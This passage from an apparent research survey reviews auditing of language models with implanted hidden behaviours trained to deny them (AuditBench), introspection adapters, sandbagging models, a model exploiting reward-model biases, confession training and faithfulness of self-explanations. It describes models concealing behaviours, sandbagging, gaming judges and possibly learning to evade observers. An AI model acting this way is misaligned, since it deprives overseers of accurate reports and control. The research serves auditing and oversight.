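Researchers can compare methods for uncovering dispositions by staging an audit. They implant a behaviour in a model, train the model to deny it, and count how often an investigator who hasn't been told what it is finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of such models, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, resembles the Jupiter case. Others include flattery, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

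Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 documents describing how a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown it in evaluations, and then played the part of PRISM-4. Many of the models still confessed when asked, so the researchers collected their confessions and rewrote them so they no longer revealed the behaviour. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten replies, and the other half with a method called KTO, which also treats the original confessions as examples to avoid. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of denial training.

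The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model under audit and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. This criterion is generous, because an auditor who did not know the answer would still have to work out which guess was right.

| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
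|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat only) | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's replies for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
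| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods take the model out of its role as an assistant or begin its answer for it, because training a model to deny its dispositions mostly affects what it says as an assistant. These methods helped only when a second model wrote a wide range of prompts and returned all the results. On its own, the investigator did not use plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the audits where it was available.

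Chatting with a model was often enough to reveal behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery. Deference is harder to spot because it appears only after at least one objection. The investigator found deference in 17 of 64 audits with chat alone, compared with 41 of 64 when it could read Petri's longer conversations. But Petri's summaries also distracted the investigator from behaviours it would otherwise have found. Its success fell from 60 of 64 audits to 37 with the animal welfare models, which withhold information when a user might harm animals.

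#### Finding evidence and understanding it

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence without helping the investigator, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. One group of models becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. The investigator had matched the evidence to a familiar chatbot fault, much as a model might when explaining its own behaviour.

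Honesty steering caused a more serious error by often making models admit to misconduct that was not among their dispositions. The investigator then followed these false leads. A confession obtained under pressure therefore needs the same checks as any other stated reason, because the pressure itself may have produced it.

The results also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour and their denials. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and had only imitated the rewritten replies. For models that had learned from conversations and been trained with KTO, the figure was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

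### Reading the text or the activations

If a model needs a piece of information to produce its answers, that information must be present somewhere in its activations. We might therefore expect methods that read activations to succeed when a model refuses to talk. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested this with three kinds of model, all trained to deny what they knew:

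- one gives hints about a secret word
- one follows instructions that reach it in encoded form
- one answers as though it knows the user's gender

The researchers gave a smaller language model a conversation with one of these models and the output of one method, then recorded how often the smaller model guessed the secret. When the questions were directly about the secret, starting the model's reply for it or having it write the user's message led to success rates above 90% for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. Methods that read activations also helped with these two secrets, though less. One such method, the logit lens, shows which words are already likely at a middle layer, and another uses a sparse autoencoder to separate activations into features that people can interpret. None of the methods worked well for the secret word.

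Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the activation methods did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations. The same methods helped in most settings on ordinary requests, where the models had to use what they knew. An investigator looking for deference would therefore do better to read the activations while the model is abandoning the answer "Jupiter" than while it is denying that it defers.

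AuditBench gives a similar ranking. For models that had learned from documents and only imitated the rewritten replies, five tools based on activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Some of these tools helped much more with a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the investigator found in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with another model that answers questions about activations. Two of the text-based methods found it in 15 of 16. With the KTO models, the activation tools did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat.

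Text-based methods did better in these comparisons. However, both studies mostly used weaker models to interpret the results, and activations are harder to interpret than text, so stronger models might have learned more from the same evidence.

### Whether a silent model is hiding anything

A model that denies a behaviour may be unable to report it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) point out in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that even before any training to deny, AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents readily described it, while those that had learned it from conversations rarely did. Inability therefore seems to be at least part of why the second group rarely did so.

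This evidence is less favourable to models than the gambling and insecure-code experiments, where models trained only on examples could often describe what they had learned. The AuditBench behaviours are more specific, and half of the training conversations did not show them. It is also doubtful that the document-trained models were examining themselves, since they could have repeated descriptions of the behaviour from their training documents.

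Prasanna and colleagues then tried to separate knowledge of a behaviour from the habit of denying it. They trained fresh copies of the original Llama model on replies that document-trained models had given to everyday requests. Under the most direct prompt, the models that had learned denial by imitation confessed in 22% of their answers, while the models trained on their replies reached 65% on average at their peak. Models trained on replies from a model with no hidden behaviour hardly ever falsely confessed to most of the 14 behaviours, so this training did not generally create confessions by itself. Knowledge of the behaviour had apparently carried over better than the denial.

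With the KTO models, the rate rose only from 0.3% to 7%. KTO may have produced a stronger habit of denial, which the copies also picked up, or it may have damaged the models' knowledge of their own behaviour, leaving little to disclose. Natural language autoencoders translate activations into text, and their readouts mentioned the hidden behaviour in 32–41% of cases for the models trained by imitation, but in only 5–6% for the KTO models. Prasanna and colleagues therefore favour the second explanation, but don't rule out the first. If they are right, some of the hardest models in AuditBench are hard to question because they have lost this knowledge, and the benchmark partly measures something other than concealment.

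### Introspection adapters

Instead of looking for a better question, researchers can train an addition to the model that makes it describe its dispositions. *Introspection Adapters* does this with a single LoRA adapter that works on many models:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one base model, each with a different known behaviour. The adapter tested on AuditBench used about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One type of copy adds mistakes when someone asks it to correct spelling, and another always recommends the cheapest home.
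2. Write general questions about unusual habits and, for each copy, answers that correctly describe its behaviour in the first person.
3. Attach the same new adapter to every copy in turn, and train only the adapter to produce the correct answers.
4. Try the adapter on copies kept out of the previous step, and have another model score its reports from 1 to 10 for accuracy. Train the adapter to prefer reports that score at least 7 over reports that score at least 2 points lower.
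5. Attach the finished adapter to new models with the same base, and ask them about their habits.

In the third step, the training minimises

L(A) = −average of log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A),

where M is the base model, Δᵢ is the set of weights that gave copy i its behaviour, A is the introspection adapter, x is a question and y is the correct description. The loss is low when the combined model gives the correct description a high probability. The copies get similar questions but need different answers, and A is the same for all of them. The adapter can therefore succeed only if its answers depend on Δᵢ, the part that differs from one copy to the next.

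#### Results and false reports

The adapter was not trained on any AuditBench models, but it correctly described the hidden behaviour of 50 of the 56 at least once. An investigator with access to it found the behaviour in 59% of audits, almost the same as the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for plain-text continuation with a helper. Larger models benefited more from adapters. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy with an adapter on new behaviours of familiar types rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion, while it stayed below 10% at every size without one.

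The main weakness is false reports. A model with the adapter attached tends to report some of the behaviours from the adapter's training even when it has none of them. The fourth step, which rewards accuracy, reduces these false reports but does not eliminate them.

The adapter may also detect a real disposition but get the details wrong. The researchers tried a version of it on two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. The adapter reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. But it typically claimed that the model would fail a certain type of question unless the user supplied a password, which was true of the sandbagging models in its own training but not of these two. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern when models detected that a concept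 had been injected but wrongly guessed that it was "apple".

A difference of 33.0% to 15.8% is also too small for a single report to settle much. If one model in ten sandbags, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model does so after one such report as

(0.1 × 0.33) / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19.

The report would roughly double the auditor's suspicion, from 10% to 19%. That justifies further tests but not a conclusion.

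#### Whose report it is

It is unclear whether an introspection adapter helps a model express what it already knows or works as an instrument that reads the model from outside. The best evidence for the first view is how little has to be added. In one experiment with Qwen3-14B, adding a single fixed vector at one layer made correct reports 2.38 times as common. Every copy of the model received the same vector, so the information that distinguished one copy's correct report from another's must have come from the copy itself.

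Other results favour the second view. When the researchers added harmless behaviours to the adapter's training, such as playing a safety-conscious medical expert, reports of misaligned behaviour on AuditBench fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. The models under audit had not changed, so the difference came from which behaviours the adapter had learned to treat as likely. The password stories are another example.

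Both views seem partly right. The model supplies the information, and the adapter influences which parts the model reports and how it describes them. An auditor may not care about the distinction as long as the report is accurate. A user who asks an ordinary model why it dropped Jupiter should care, because a model that reports correctly with an adapter may not be able to do so without one. *Introspection Adapters* does not claim that the method produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense. Researchers could use Atkinson and colleagues' method to check whether the report relies on the same weights as the behaviour.

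### Dispositions that nobody implanted

Implanted behaviours may be easier to find, as well as to name, than ordinary ones because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. This distorted results in an earlier version of the study by Cywiński and colleagues, where the training for two of the models contained no unrelated conversations. Information about the secrets became so prominent in those models' activations that reading the activations looked far more effective for recovering the secret word than it does in the corrected version.

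Training may also teach introspection adapters to ignore dispositions that every copy of the model shares, because it rewards descriptions of what makes each copy different. If Llama already tended to give way before the fine-tuning, which is the kind of disposition we are interested in, every copy would have that tendency and it would never appear in a correct answer. The researchers tested for this problem by starting from a model that already had an AuditBench behaviour and training an adapter on copies of it. The adapter reported the original behaviour in 8–10% of its answers, compared with 22–26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. The adapter can therefore report a shared disposition, but less often, and the disposition in this test was still one that researchers had implanted.

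Two later studies examine dispositions closer to ordinary ones. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website. Training a model for one task can make it more willing to help with harmful requests as a side effect. The researchers measured this change by scoring each model's replies from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance and subtracting the base model's average score. They then trained adapters to describe the changes, and report that the adapters also worked on new models and new categories of harm. Although the changes were unplanned, the correct answers still came from measuring the models' behaviour, and they concerned differences from a known base model.

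Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, do without self-reports altogether. They fine-tune a small, randomly chosen share of a model's trainable weights on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. Their measure is

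R = (score after training a fraction of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

An earlier search found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it has not, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adapter's weights gave an R of 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours. Training too many weights removes the difference, because the model can then learn any of the behaviours.

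This method works on dispositions that nobody planned, and the model has no opportunity to deny them. But the auditor must already suspect something close to the right behaviour, and some behaviours are harder to learn than others whether or not the model has them. In one experiment, all five models struggled to learn to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that had a hidden habit of doing so. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

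### What a disposition is and why it exists

An AuditBench investigator succeeds if it names the model's behaviour. Once it correctly guesses that a model defers to users who are wrong, the audit ends without anyone investigating what in the user's message makes the model defer. Adapters also train on answers that describe a habit without giving a reason for it, such as "I add mistakes when correcting spelling".

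In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the automated rater that scores answers during training. The model developed dozens of odd habits that all served the aim of scoring well with the rater. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of the four human teams that audited the model discovered this objective. When other researchers attached an introspection adapter to an open replica of the model, it reported 16 of 52 habits over 100 questions, compared with 2 without the adapter, but it never mentioned the aim that connected them.

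The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, so even 16 is more than its training prepared it for. Someone reading the list might also guess the aim, but only by inferring it from the habits, as an outside observer does. A successful audit of the Jupiter model would establish that it gives way to objections, but the auditor would still need counterfactual tests to learn what in an objection makes it do so.

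## Training models to explain their own decisions

Each counterfactual test gives researchers a correct answer about what influenced a model, and they can use thousands of these answers as training examples. In the Jupiter conversation, they would record whether the model still gives in without the remark about Mercury's size, and train the model to report the result when a user asks.

The outcome of this training also helps show why a model explained its decisions badly. It may have lacked the necessary information, or it may have had the information but not learned to put it into an explanation. If training teaches it to explain decisions accurately, including decisions unlike those in the examples, the information was recoverable. This doesn't show that the information was private to the model, because the examples also reveal patterns in its behaviour that any reader could learn. Binder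 and colleagues' comparison with a second model can help test this too. If the second model learns to explain the decisions equally well from the same examples, the information wasn't private.

Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report how heavily they weigh attributes, and introspection adapters make models describe implanted habits. Both methods get models to report general tendencies, but the user in the Jupiter conversation wanted to know what caused one particular answer.

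### Rewarding the right mentions

Most of these methods start with a counterfactual test of whether some cue changed the model's answer. In supervised training, researchers then show the model the correct explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanations, and training makes the high-reward ones more likely.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use reinforcement learning with a simple reward. In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether the motive is being helpful or taking credit. It chooses being helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model switches to taking credit. A faithful explanation of the new choice should mention the secrecy, but should leave it out if the word had made no difference.

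| | Explanation mentions the cue | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Cue changes the decision | Reward 1 | Reward 0 |
| Cue does not change the decision | Reward 0 | Reward 1 |

The correct explanation depends on what the current model decides, so the researchers recompute the reward at every step of training.

Before trying this, they used supervised training to teach Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no when asked whether a cue had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the measured effects rose from near zero to over 0.66. But the models still had trouble mentioning the same cues when they explained their decisions. Reinforcement learning raised phi, the correlation between mentioning a cue and being influenced by it, from near zero to as much as 0.664 on the kinds of question used in training, and to 0.691 on a set of questions kept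 out of training.

The skill carried over to new questions much better than to new kinds of cue. Llama improved slightly at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion after training only on random words, but training on opinions did not help it disclose the influence of random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

A model could also earn this reward without learning to explain anything. If cues rarely matter, it can never mention them, although this earns no credit under phi. Cheah and colleagues also checked whether the models were shortening their explanations to avoid risky mentions of cues or copying out large parts of the question, and report no sign of either.

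Training could also change the model's decisions instead of its explanations. If the model learned to ignore inserted words and never mention them, it would earn the full reward every time. Users might welcome such a model, but it would be no better at explaining itself. The high phi scores show that this did not happen completely, since phi can be high only if some cues still change decisions.

### Crediting a suggestion only when it mattered

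Suppose a user asks which planet has the shortest day, adds that it is probably Jupiter, and gets the answer "Jupiter". That answer is further evidence for the user's view if the model would have given it anyway, but not if the model said Jupiter only because the user did.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, test for this by removing the suggestion and asking the question four more times. They count the suggestion as influential if the model's original answer matched it and at most one of the four new answers does. If the original answer did not match, or if at least three of the new ones do, they count the suggestion as not influential. They leave out the cases in between. The model has to end its response with a line that names the information it relied on, or "none". They score these lines by balanced accuracy:

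balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions that the model credits + share of other suggestions that it does not credit).

A model would score 0.50 by guessing, by always crediting the user or by never crediting the user. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited the user for between 1% and 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited the user for 55% of influential suggestions and correctly gave no credit for 77% of the others, so its score is ½ × (0.55 + 0.77) = 0.66. GPT-5 mini credited the user for 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of the others, so it gave credit almost regardless of influence. The models were asked to disclose influence, unlike those in Young's hint experiments, but most still usually left it out.

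The CREDIT training method keeps the model's own reasoning and answer and replaces only the last line. If the suggestion influenced the answer, CREDIT inserts a line naming the suggestion and stating that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise, it inserts "none". Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and all four open models Zhou and colleagues trained scored between 0.85 and 0.90 on the same test. When they shuffled the new lines among the examples, the score stayed at chance, so the improvement did not come from learning the format.

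They also trained a model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its chain of thought. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 there but still 0.50 in the final answer. Cheah and colleagues' models could likewise say whether a cue had mattered and then omit it from an explanation. A model can evidently learn to report an influence in one place without reporting it in another, so researchers need to train models to report influences in the text that users will read.

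It is less clear which kind of training works best. When Zhou and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with Cheah and colleagues' reward, the model stayed at chance, but their version left out parts of the original set-up.

Chance is also too weak a baseline for the high scores. A rule that attributes an answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two match would score between 0.76 and 0.89 without any self-knowledge, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. In cases like the Jupiter one above, where the answer and the suggestion always match, this rule can't separate copied answers from independent ones, but the trained models partly could. They also did better than an untrained model asked whether it knew the answer, so they were probably not just attributing their answers to the user on hard questions.

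After training, Qwen3-8B still made a mistake in about one response in six, mostly because it confused agreeing with a source and relying on it. Training on four sources of information (users, retrieved passages, software tools and other AI models) partly carried over to new sources. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at judging whether it had relied on the other sources, so it had not learned a general method for doing this.

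### Surprising behaviour in real conversations

In these experiments, researchers choose the possible cause in advance and the model only has to judge whether it mattered. A user who asks "why?" usually doesn't know what the cause might be. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to find unplanned behaviour and its causes:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
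2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Another model checks how well the results support the investigator's explanation.

One of the behaviours was a mistake Gemma 3 27B made when a user asked it to explain some code. The code included a function that picks a random number and takes two inputs called "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The original names had suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". The model kept the story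 a comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted".

Karvonen and colleagues used these investigations to train models in two ways. For counterfactual prediction, they showed the model its own answer and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. For open-ended explanation, they asked the model why it had behaved as it did and trained it to reproduce the investigator's account.

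Claude Opus investigated Qwen3-8B, the smaller of the two models Karvonen and colleagues trained, so some of what Qwen3-8B learned may have come from Opus. To avoid this, the researchers had the larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, investigate itself. Both models became much better at counterfactual prediction, on new investigations from the same source and on conversations generated by a red-teaming tool. They also became better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although the training had not targeted hints. According to the researchers, earlier training of this kind had carried over only from one type of hint to another, or from one set of questions to another.

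Open-ended explanations are closer to what users want, but training improved them much less. When the researchers asked why a model had given an answer, the 397-billion-parameter model's accuracy at identifying whether the hint was responsible rose from 0.59 to 0.68, while the smaller model did not improve. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.64 when reading the same conversations as the larger model. On the new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

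The difference probably has to do with the training examples. Rerunning the model shows whether an edit changes the behaviour, but it doesn't confirm the whole explanation. Karvonen and colleagues think many of the investigator's explanations are partly wrong or incomplete. A model trained on such examples can learn what a well-supported explanation looks like without learning how to find a true one.

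They also tested whether tools that read activations could identify the missing causes. Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits no better than it did from the conversation alone when it was given natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or a model trained to answer questions about activations. The readouts usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder readouts explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases. These tools had worked better in audits of implanted behaviour, where a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt can reveal the behaviour.

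### Whether another model learns it equally well

The trained models' predictions about new investigations were about as accurate as those of Opus 4.8, which had no special training on them. This suggests that careful reading was enough for most of the task. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict Qwen's behaviour, and did the same for Llama's. In each case, the model predicting the other did as well as the model predicting itself.

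An earlier experiment with nearly the same pair of models had the opposite result. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B exam questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end. They trained one copy of Qwen and one of Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. The trained Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the trained Llama and 8.9% for Qwen without training.

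The models differed slightly, since Li and colleagues name the base version of Llama, not the one trained to follow instructions. But the difference in the questions probably matters more. To predict what Qwen would answer without the hint, a copy of Qwen can answer the exam question itself, while Llama has to learn which mistakes Qwen makes. Comparing that answer with the hinted one also shows whether the hint mattered. Karvonen and colleagues instead asked how an edit would affect how often a behaviour appears across many long responses, which a model can't find out by answering once. Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar found that training helped models predict single responses but not rates.

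Karvonen and colleagues also removed behaviour that varied for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a small edit. Private information might help most with quirks like this, though they report that their main conclusions were the same without the filter.

Li and colleagues found a self-advantage on two other tasks. In one, the explainers predicted how replacing an activation inside Qwen would change its output. Qwen was correct 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. In the other, they described which inputs activate a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B did better at this than a much larger Llama, but only about as well as Llama-3-8B, a very similar model. Having similar activations seems to matter more on this task than being the same model.

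*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a larger advantage.

In this 2026 paper, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an additional role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer uses the same network as the assistant and can draw on the same activations, but training rewards it only for accuracy. Examples include questions about what the assistant will do next and about hidden instructions behind a reply, such as an order to talk like a pirate.

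The researchers tested the observer on new tasks, such as detecting when the assistant had changed an ethical judgement to suit the user. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it gives a case with the behaviour a higher probability than a case without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. Two larger models that learned from the same examples scored 0.684 and 0.647.

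Privileged access can't explain this whole gap, because a more capable outside model with none of this training scored 0.828 just by reading the conversations. The two trained outsiders must have been poor monitors for other reasons too. The observer's lead over 0.828 is a fairer estimate of its advantage, but that lead could reflect its training as well as its access. The researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or has learned a good model of the assistant.

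### Explanations that keep up with the model

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Suppose a model originally answers A with a hint and B without it, so the correct explanation is that removing the hint changes the answer to B. If the model answers B either way by the end of training, that explanation is no longer correct, but the model will still give it if it has memorised the explanations it was trained on.

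Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that models often describe their new behaviour instead. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and never updated them, while minimising

L = −average of log p(e | q) + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers).

Here q is a question about what would happen without a cue, and e is the correct explanation for the original model. The KL term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty reduces the change in behaviour but doesn't eliminate it.

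The trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than the original behaviour they had been based on. When the two behaviours required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories, and 63% for refusals of requests from users in different roles. The researchers call this introspective coupling.

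Explanations also tracked changes in behaviour caused by other training. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues added examples of warm, empathetic replies, which make models more sycophantic, but no explanations of the new behaviour. The model's explanations changed along with its answers. In another, they taught the model answers to nonsense questions it could not have seen before, and it correctly explained the effect of hints on those answers 90.5% of the time.

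#### When it happens

The penalty on changes in behaviour was essential in the main experiments. Without it, the model's behaviour moved much further from the original, and its explanations fitted the original behaviour better than the current one. Guo and colleagues think the training explanations have to remain mostly true of the model while it learns. To test this, they regenerated the explanations at every step and made a fixed share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were right. At 60% or below, the model's explanations fitted both the original and the current behaviour poorly.

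This threshold does not always hold. When the researchers took all the explanations from Llama, coupling still occurred, even though Llama's explanations agreed with the original Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Accuracy fell from 88% with Qwen's explanations to 69% with Llama's. Perhaps another model's consistent differences disrupt coupling less than random errors do. In a conference abstract, Guo and colleagues say coupling occurs "only when" the training explanations stay similar enough to the model's behaviour. They are more cautious in the full paper, because an experiment with different learning rates produced evidence against this account.

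The behaviour must also vary, because a model that refuses every harmful request whatever role the user claims can learn to output "my answer would not change" without learning anything about itself. Each model learned about only one kind of cue, which the question always identified.

#### Whether this is introspection

To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the changed model. It was right 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model explaining itself. The fresh copy was almost the same model and had learned from up-to-date explanations, so this is better evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself than a comparison with an unrelated model would be.

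The researchers also copied activations from one question into another and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. These effects had a correlation of 0.89, so activations that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation too. Some correlation is expected, because both tasks begin with the same exam question and depend on how the model reads it. The model trained without the penalty had a correlation of 0.527 even though it showed no coupling.

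In the simplest explanation, which Binder and colleagues suggested for their models, the model works out what it would answer without the cue and reports the result. The same weights produce its ordinary answers and this imagined one, so its explanations would automatically reflect any change in those weights. This kind of introspection does not require the model to remember or inspect an earlier decision, and Guo and colleagues do not claim that it does.

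This ability would still help the user in the Jupiter conversation. If a model could work out that it would have kept Jupiter had the user not objected, it could truthfully name the objection as the cause. But the user would have to suggest the objection as a possible cause, since none of this training taught the model to find causes on its own.

### Confessions

If ordinary training penalises a model's faults, it also discourages the model from reporting them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honest reporting separately. After the model answers, it receives a further message requesting a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed and assesses whether it followed each one. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses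 no reward by admitting a violation.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but not all of the sentences had those lengths. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it hid would be higher, because the total includes cases where it followed its instructions. If it broke them in 40% of cases, for instance, it hid 11% of its violations. OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the separate reward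 for confessions.

Almost all the missed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. This is a serious limitation for tacit dispositions, because a model can confess only what it recognises. If the user's objection convinced the model that Mercury has the shortest day, the model would not know it had anything to confess. Even if it recognised the mistake, it would confess that the answer was wrong without explaining what had made it change its answer.

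### What training can distort

A judge that scores explanations may reward convincing ones over true ones. OpenAI argues that it is generally easier for a model to support the truth with evidence than to invent a story that satisfies the judge. That is plausible when the explanation is about sentence lengths, which the judge can count. But "I gave way because you sounded certain" and "I gave way because you mentioned Mercury's size" fit the Jupiter conversation equally well, and a judge that reads only the conversation will probably prefer whichever sounds more natural. Training on such ratings could make rationalisations more persuasive without making them more accurate.

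Rewards based on rerunning the model on edited inputs avoid this problem, but they cover only the cues that researchers thought to edit. Researchers could reward open-ended explanations that help another model predict the effects of new edits, but an explanation can score well on average and still omit a cause.

Training can also change the model's behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about the original model. Li and colleagues avoided this by leaving the original unchanged and training a copy to explain it, though the copy was then not strictly explaining itself. When the same network has to make the decisions and explain them, researchers can penalise changes in behaviour, but they also need to rerun the edited inputs after training because the penalty may not prevent every change. In the observer experiment, training changed the assistant's responses despite a similar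 penalty. Asking the assistant directly also became much more informative, with the average score rising from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers could not tell whether the assistant had become better at reporting on itself or had changed in ways that made its behaviour easier to detect.

Developers could also undo the benefit by penalizing a model for what it reports. If they tried to stop it from giving way by penalizing it whenever it admitted doing so, it could learn either to stand firm or to stop admitting when it gives way. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

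## A procedure for checking one stated reason

Most people who receive an explanation from a model can't retrain the model. Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen applications for a bookkeeping job. The model rejects one applicant and gives a 14-month gap in her employment as the reason. The employer can test whether the gap caused the rejection by editing her application and running it again. Phi and the simulatability gain can't answer this question because they average over many explanations.

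### A published test of stated rejections

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested reasons of this kind. The candidates are possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. The model picks an answer, then says which other option it ruled out and what that option's profile lacked. Rastogi adds a sentence that supplies the missing fact and asks the question again in a new session.

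In one question, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi took a sentence about a director who died in 2010 from another film's profile, changed the title to *The Hole in the Wall*, and added the sentence to that film's profile. The sentence was false, but it supplied the detail that the model had cited as missing, and the model now chose *The Hole in the Wall*. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change the choice. Neither sentence had any effect when Rastogi added it to the profile of a film that the model had not mentioned.

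The overall results are less clear. In the first of three designs, three small open models chose among four options. On 25 questions, only the missing fact led the model to choose the option it had ruled out, and on 7 questions only the irrelevant sentence did. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about 5 percentage points over roughly 380 questions. It was not significant with three other models, or when the original three chose among six options.

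The strongest result came from an edit unrelated to the stated reason. With six options, adding an irrelevant sentence to an option's profile drew the model to that option more often if the model had ruled it out than if it had not mentioned it (36 questions against 9). The option that a model names as ruled out is often its second choice, and almost any edit to a close second may change the outcome. Rastogi accepts that the cause of the original decisions remains unknown. The employer therefore needs comparison edits as well as the obvious one.

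### 1. Turn the reason into a claim that could be false

The employer should first check whether the application contains a gap. In a pilot for Rastogi's study, about 32% of the specific complaints were about facts that the profile did include.

"She has a gap in her employment" may be true without explaining why the model rejected her application. The employer should test whether the model would reject this application less often if it showed continuous employment. The employer should also decide in advance how large a drop in the rejection rate would matter, such as 10 percentage points.

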